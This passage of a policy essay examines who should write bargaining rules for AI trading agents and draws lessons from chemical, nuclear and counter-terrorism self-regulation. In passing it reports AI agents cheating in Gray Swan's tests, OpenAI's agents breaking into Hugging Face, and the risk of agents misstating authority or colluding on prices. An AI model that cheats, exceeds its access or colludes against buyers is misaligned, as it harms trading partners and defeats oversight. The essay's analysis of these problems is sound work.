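Members also accuse some outsiders of copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This can give the new model much of the original's ability at low cost. The Australian Financial Review's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Collaborate to Combat Chinese AI Model Theft* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect such attempts. They could hardly discuss their detection methods with the companies they suspect. But a rule on how long an offer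 stands wouldn't help anyone copy a model. The dispute would matter if the consortium wanted to distribute its members' negotiation records as training examples, but it could use examples written by people instead.

Anthropic distinguishes copying models from publishing their weights. Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", alongside its call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

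A harder question is whether members could trust Chinese developers to keep a promise about bargaining. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites a report by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the year to June 2026. Members might reasonably doubt that the other five would keep such a promise.

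Yet Chinese companies have already made safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the same commitments as Cohere and all six current members of the Forum, according to The Logic. The signatories promised to test their models for severe risks and not to release any whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These covered safety testing, security and transparency, so they don't show how the companies would treat a trading partner. Still, the two sets of commitments suggest that Chinese developers are willing to make public promises, both among themselves and with foreign competitors.

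A public rule with an outside test also requires less trust than an exchange of secrets. If DeepSeek's agent breaks the rule on binding offers, its trading partners can see the breach, whereas Anthropic may never find out if DeepSeek misuses a confidential report on a flaw in Claude.

The last reason is that six companies may draft a rule faster than 60, although the Forum's members took 20 months to reach their information-sharing agreement. At most, this supports having a small drafting team, and outsiders could still vote on the finished draft. Alibaba and several Forum members already belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, so they can evidently work in the same organisation.

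American law may also treat the two kinds of cooperation differently. Mills describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats such as distillation without breaking antitrust law. Its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would remain. The exemption would therefore protect talks about threats, for which a closed group makes most sense, but probably not talks about how agents divide gains. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that the central antitrust question is whether cooperation between competitors is likely to harm consumers, for example through exclusion or coordinated prices. A closed group that wrote a rule for dividing gains would risk both of these harms.

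### What the excluded companies say

The Canadian developer Cohere has published one of the most detailed objections, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. Gomez agrees that AI needs safeguards. "The dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate", he writes, and over whose interests they protect. He calls the leading companies' plans "a cartel by any other name".

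Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975, the SEC recognised three rating firms for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. According to Gomez, the SEC never published criteria for recognising others, and 25 years later there were still only three. The comparison doesn't fit the Frontier Model Forum very well, because the Forum publishes its entry conditions. The warning applies better to SAFA, whose planners hadn't decided who could join.

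"Cartel" usually means a group of competitors that fixes prices or limits supply. Joint safety tests normally do neither, and a common format for offers wouldn't either. But if the developers behind most sellers' agents agreed to have those agents hold out for two thirds of every gain, they would be close to a cartel.

Gomez also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Cohere sells to organisations that want more control over their AI. In June, when the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he described the choice facing the G7 countries as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom" (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*). He told Nolan that the restrictions had "woken everyone up" (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Whatever his motives, the episode gives foreign companies reason for concern. If an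 agent needed an American consortium's certificate to trade, a US government decision could shut a Canadian café chain out of the market.

Cohere's CEO objects to leaving AI safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley", according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Cohere also signed an open letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang in support of open models. In BetaKit's report on the letter, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst argues for open weights, saying "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it".

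Frosst makes a good argument for letting the café chain run and modify its own agent, but that control doesn't give the chain a say in the rules. A company with complete control of its model still has to use whatever marker for a binding offer its trading partners recognise.

Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter too, so the Forum is not united against open weights. But not all of its members' staff favor them. Krywko quotes Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who argued on social media that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Ball was not setting company policy, but Moonshot would have some reason to worry if people with that view decided which agents may trade.

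### Ways to reduce the harm

Observer seats would let excluded developers attend meetings and comment without voting. They would be most useful for spotting rules that only look neutral. Suppose a draft required the developer's servers to sign every offer. Anthropic could easily provide this for Claude, but a copy of Kimi in the roaster's office has no connection to Moonshot's servers. The rule would shut that copy out without mentioning open weights. An observer from Moonshot or Mistral would probably notice, and the group could ask for the owner's signature instead. But the members could ignore the warning and later cite the observer's presence as a sign of support.

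Publishing draft rules for public comment would reach more people. The Frontier Model Forum is already doing this with its draft framework on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It is taking comments from outside experts and organisations until 21 December, and promises to review them with its members and use the relevant ones. Outsiders could therefore influence the text, but the members decide which comments are relevant. A group drafting a norm on bargaining should also publish the comments and answer the main objections, so that commenters can see whether anyone considered their complaints.

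Free conformance tests would remove one cost of following the rule. The test would have to cover the whole agent, including its weights, instructions and tools, because a pass for the original Kimi is no evidence that a retrained copy would pass. The company using the agent would therefore take the test, and retake it after any important change. The consortium could reasonably pay for the tests, since its members' customers would benefit from more reliable trading partners.

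A certificate would also need to show that the agent in the deal is the one that passed. The tester could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, but the roaster could show the chain that fingerprint while running a different model. Some processors can solve this problem by signing a statement of which software they have loaded. Mills notes that in April the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, urged the US government to support hardware-enforced trust for agents.

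This method would suit open weights fairly well, because anyone could download the model and check that its fingerprint matched. But the choice of hardware could still exclude Chinese companies. Hugging Face reports that Chinese developers are releasing models with explicit support for Chinese-made chips. If the consortium accepted signatures only from American processors, an agent running on a Chinese chip would fail the check even if it traded honestly.

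The most important protection would be a duty to treat every compliant agent alike, except where the law requires a refusal. Members' agents would accept any agent that met the published requirements, whoever had built its model, and turn away a member's agent that didn't. This could be expensive for members. One of the two worst models in Gray Swan's tests of cheating on ordinary tasks came from Google, so a founder's product might well fail a similar test for trade. An independent appeal body would have to enforce the duty.

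A rule can apply equally to everyone and still be unfair. If every seller's agent must claim two thirds of the gain, the café chain loses the same amount whether the roaster uses Claude or Kimi. Only a say in setting the rule would help the chain. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. AI executives had offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards, and Brookings recommends accepting it if governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the standards.

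That could give buyers and small sellers some representation, at least in G7 countries. It wouldn't represent China, which isn't in the G7, or the exporter in Yunnan. Both sides need a rule on binding offers and neither has much reason to oppose one, so the developers could take their draft of that rule to an international standards body where Chinese companies already have a say. A rule for dividing gains would be much harder to settle there, because buyers and sellers disagree about it and both would be represented.

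## Studies of self-regulation in other industries

No consortium of AI developers has yet written rules for how agents bargain, so evidence on how well such rules work has to come from older industries. American chemical companies ran a programme to reduce pollution, with disappointing results. American nuclear operators seem to have done much better with safety. There is less research on a forum of internet platforms, but its members are more like AI developers. In all three cases, companies wrote rules that were supposed to protect people who had no vote on them, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

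### A code without penalties

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety, and dealings with neighbours, suppliers and customers. Every member had to adopt it.

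In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided how and by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals may agree to impose on each other.

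The study covers 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants. The pollution figures come from a public register kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the register, whether or not they belong to any association.

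King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, basing the weights on the size of spill that requires an emergency response. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and the firm improves if its score falls from one year to the next.

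Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that looked only at how a firm's record changed when it joined or left. In that test, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so the test had little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

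Over the same ten years, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. If the association had published only its members' totals, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have changed non-members' behaviour more than members', by directing public pressure at non-members. A certificate for AI agents could likewise make buyers suspicious of an uncertified Mistral model without making the certified models more honest.

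Repeating this study for AI agents would require records of prices and broken agreements from before the norm took effect, for both members' and outsiders' agents. The chemical data existed because a public agency required them. No comparable register exists for deals between agents, and a consortium would have little reason to collect data on its rivals' customers.

### What the missing penalties did

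Economists expect two problems when a voluntary code has no penalties. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may adopt the code on paper without doing the work it requires (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, where each firm can leave the work to others because the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry.

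King and Lenox compare a code of this kind to a smoke screen, because it makes all members look alike. Without a code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Membership is also a form of insurance, because after an accident a company can argue that it was following accepted practice.

The pollution figures do not support other scholars' reasonable theory that informal pressure would be enough. These scholars thought executives might be ashamed to come last, absorb new values from their peers or pick up useful techniques at the thousands of meetings and other forums the association held each year.

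The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier. The statistical models also explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved. And the codes covered much more than routine emissions. A company might do little about those and still work hard to prevent an explosion, so a poor record on pollution doesn't show whether the programme made plants safer. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, looks instead at work accidents that kill someone or put at least three people in hospital.

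Later work on pollution supports the original result. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from other firms in ways that also affect how much they pollute. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its emissions. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and found higher emissions at members' plants.

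By then the industry had changed the programme. Its defenders replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. King later became more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

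The evidence since then is less encouraging. The programme introduced third-party certification in 2005, but this was followed by no statistically significant change in how fast emissions fell at members' plants relative to other plants. One possible reason is that an audit of a management system checks whether a company has procedures, not whether it pollutes less. The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 (*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025)). Those figures don't include non-members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the reduction.

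A norm for AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. A rule that every developer must have a policy on honest negotiation would resemble the old codes, and an auditor could approve the policy without ever watching an agent negotiate. If the rule instead allowed an agent to misstate its authority in no more than one test in 1,000, the auditor could count the misstatements.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

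After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American nuclear plants responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members are the plants' operators. INPO writes standards for running a plant safely and sends teams, which include people from other operators, to check that plants meet them.

The main study is *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees. It describes how the US nuclear power industry transformed its safety standards, operations and management after the Three Mile Island accident, and treats the success of self-regulation as a surprise. The title refers to the operators' belief that a disaster at one plant would damage them all, which gave well-run companies a strong reason to care about badly run ones on the other side of the country.

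INPO uses that fear at an annual conference, where it shows chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst in a session closed to outsiders, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive at the bottom has to face peers whose businesses are at risk. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, but its member companies graded themselves, while INPO bases its ranking on independent inspections.

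INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, so an operator that ignored its peers risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

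It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator belonged, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to identify faults at particular plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* also gives the public a role, alongside private bodies such as INPO.

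The system also had gaps. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accused the NRC of abandoning its responsibilities. POGO said that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing from at least 62 plants, although the NRC had listed some of the problems as resolved as early as 1978. POGO was campaigning for stricter regulation, and it was criticizing the NRC rather than INPO. Even so, its report is a reason not to assume that a public regulator will catch whatever an industry's own inspectors miss.

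INPO's secrecy would also be hard to defend in a body that set rules for trade. The neighbours of a nuclear plant mainly want it not to melt down. Its operator wants the same, so the neighbours can benefit from a confidential ranking without seeing it. The café chain and the roaster's developer have no such common interest in the price of coffee, so the chain would have less reason to trust a ranking that only developers could see.

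### Would AI developers fear each other's failures?

Trade associations tend to adopt environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes in several American industries. The plan for SAFA fits that pattern. But an industry can repair its reputation by changing either its behaviour or what people think of it, as King and Lenox point out in the case of chemicals. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, whereas a chemical company suffers from its pollution only when its reputation is damaged. The chemical industry's association could therefore help its members with good publicity alone.

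AI developers do share a reputation to some extent. If an agent caused a disaster, Congress might restrict every developer, including those with better safeguards. A small group also has less trouble with free riding. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $9 million and saves its industry $60 million in lost trust. If six developers share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would pay for the measure alone. If 160 chemical companies share it, each gains only $375,000, so none would pay for it alone.

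But developers compete for customers much more than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition in nuclear power. A scandal over Claude might send Anthropic's customers to OpenAI. Developers are also easier to tell apart than chemical companies were, partly because their products have well-known names and outsiders such as Gray Swan publish comparisons. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the class action named OpenAI. A developer with a good record may therefore gain more from advertising the difference than from helping a rival improve, which would be good for customers but would weaken the fear of each other's failures that INPO depended on.

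A bad bargaining norm would probably not cause a disaster. If agents overcharged small buyers by $50 on each of 10 million deals, the buyers would lose $500 million in total, but no single buyer would lose enough to make the news. Participants in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't seem to notice that they had the weaker agent. The sellers, who are also the developers' customers, would be pleased with their results. The $60 million in lost trust in the calculation above would shrink towards zero, so developers would have little reason to spend $9 million.

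Some failures of agents would be more visible. A faulty update might make thousands of agents back out of deals on the same morning, or criminals might use forged authority to empty company accounts. News of either could make businesses wary of all purchasing agents, whoever built them. Fear of such a scandal could therefore give developers a reason to support rules on agents' authority and binding offers. It would do little to prevent a rule that quietly gave sellers two thirds of the gain from every deal, unless someone outside the group collected and published prices. Collusion between sellers' agents would also be hard to detect, because customers see a high price but can't tell why it is high.

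### The forum that shares terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is probably the closest parallel in technology. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. It had 39 members by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), and 44 by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic and TikTok joined in 2025.

Its best-known product is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. If YouTube finds a video made by a terrorist group, it can add the video's hash to the database with a label. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. If someone then uploads the same video to JustPaste.it, a small site for sharing text and pictures, the site can find the matching hash in the database and review the video under its own rules. A small company can therefore use what larger ones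 have found without building its own collection.

To join GIFCT, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. It must also support civil society's work against extremism and be willing to explore new technical tools. GIFCT helps applicants meet these conditions for free, and three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 as a result. The reports modestly benefit people outside the group, and they came from an entry condition that the members themselves wrote.

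The founders have kept much of the control. GIFCT's *Governance* gives Meta, Microsoft and YouTube seats on the Operating Board, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year. A human rights assessment recommended a broader board in 2021. GIFCT changed its structure in 2024, and members elected Discord and Twitch for 2026, so the founders hold three of the five seats. GIFCT plans to add another elected seat, which would leave the founders with half. The companies on the board provide the operating budget. Elections don't guarantee small companies a seat, since Twitch belongs to Amazon.

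According to GIFCT, X (formerly Twitter) left the group in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work. X could stay in business after leaving, whereas a stockbroker expelled by FINRA could not. Being free to leave protects members from bad rules, but it also means that GIFCT can't do much to a large company that stops cooperating.

People whose posts match a hash have less protection. A journalist might upload part of an attack video as evidence and find that several sites had removed it. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, so the journalist can't look up the hash, and a researcher can't sample the entries to estimate how many are mistakes. Members may delete their own hashes, sometimes after another member objects, but GIFCT's description of the process includes no direct appeal for the person who posted the material.

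GIFCT can reply that a match never removes anything automatically, because each company makes its own decision, and that members must let users appeal. It also publishes more about the database than a purely private system would. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. About 92% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour. Three quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% were for imminent and credible threats. Glorification is harder to define than a threat, so most of the database depends on judgements that outsiders would most want to check.

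According to the same report, members had left feedback on about 2% of the hashes, and the great majority of it agreed with the label. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but those hashes may not be representative, and no other member had commented on the remaining 98%. An outside auditor could check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, which would answer much of the objection without showing terrorists what the database contains.

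The database's categories have also widened. It originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list of al-Qaida and ISIL entities. In 2019 GIFCT added material that attackers filmed themselves, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. It consulted outside groups on these changes, and each has an obvious justification. But GIFCT, which began by borrowing a public list, now applies its own criteria, based on what its members broadly agree about. A consortium for AI agents could widen its rules in a similar way, starting with forged identities, which everyone condemns, and moving on to "unreasonable" bargaining.

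GIFCT has an Independent Advisory Committee, with a majority of members from civil society and a minority from governments and international bodies. The Operating Board reviews the committee's membership. In its report on 2022 and 2023, the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee (2024) asked for annual summits with wider engagement among member companies, civil society and governments. GIFCT accepts that civil society and governments should be involved. *Bridging Sectors* (Fink and Lebsack, 2026), written by two GIFCT employees, describes their involvement as a founding principle of GIFCT's work. In 2025, 178 people from 40 countries took part in GIFCT's working groups.

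Outsiders can take part in a decision without being able to block it. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists an 18 November announcement of a new Independent Advisory Council, and GIFCT says it wants its arrangements for outside advice to be more flexible and to draw more on expertise. A flexible council could bring in the right specialist quickly, but it could also make a persistent critic easier to replace, so it matters a lot who appoints the members.

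No study of GIFCT compares with the one on chemical companies. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, and GIFCT activated its procedure for responding to attacks 14 times. These figures measure activity, but they don't show how much less terrorist material people saw or how many lawful posts were removed. GIFCT's record is therefore better evidence about how such a body governs itself than about whether its rules work.

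### Conditions that recur

In later work, King identifies three features of the more effective programmes: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The three cases here broadly fit this pattern, although they differ in how much outsiders can find out.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | GIFCT |
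|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association never used | Low ranking among peers, and a regulator that could close a plant | No fines or expulsions in its latest annual report |
| Outside supervision | Environmental law, but no outside check on the codes | The NRC | Advisers without a vote on the board |
| Shared exposure to failure | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong when an attack video spreads between sites |
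| Published results | Emissions of every large plant, in a public register | INPO's rankings stay private | Totals and labels, but not the hashes |

INPO had the best reported results and the strongest penalties, supervision and shared fear. It achieved this without publishing rankings, perhaps because the NRC could inspect the plants itself. Responsible Care had excellent public data on emissions, but its members didn't improve faster than other firms. Publication seems to help only if somebody uses the figures to put pressure on particular companies. King and Lenox conclude that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. They suggest a public agency, an independent certifier, the press or a campaign group.

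Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. INPO also had few members and little competition between them, either of which might explain its success. All three bodies are also well known and lasted, whereas a voluntary code that collapsed within a year would have attracted less research.

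The best-supported lesson is that companies that sign a code that has no penalties may behave no better than companies that don't sign. Two studies of thousands of plants support this, although both examined the same programme. The evidence that self-regulation can work under a strong public regulator comes mostly from one industry and from a historical account with no comparison group.

The cases also provide little evidence about rules that take money from outsiders and give it to members' customers, because neither the chemical industry's body nor GIFCT had to decide how much a buyer should pay. The chemical code favoured its members mainly by letting them look responsible without doing more, and GIFCT favours its founders by giving them board seats.
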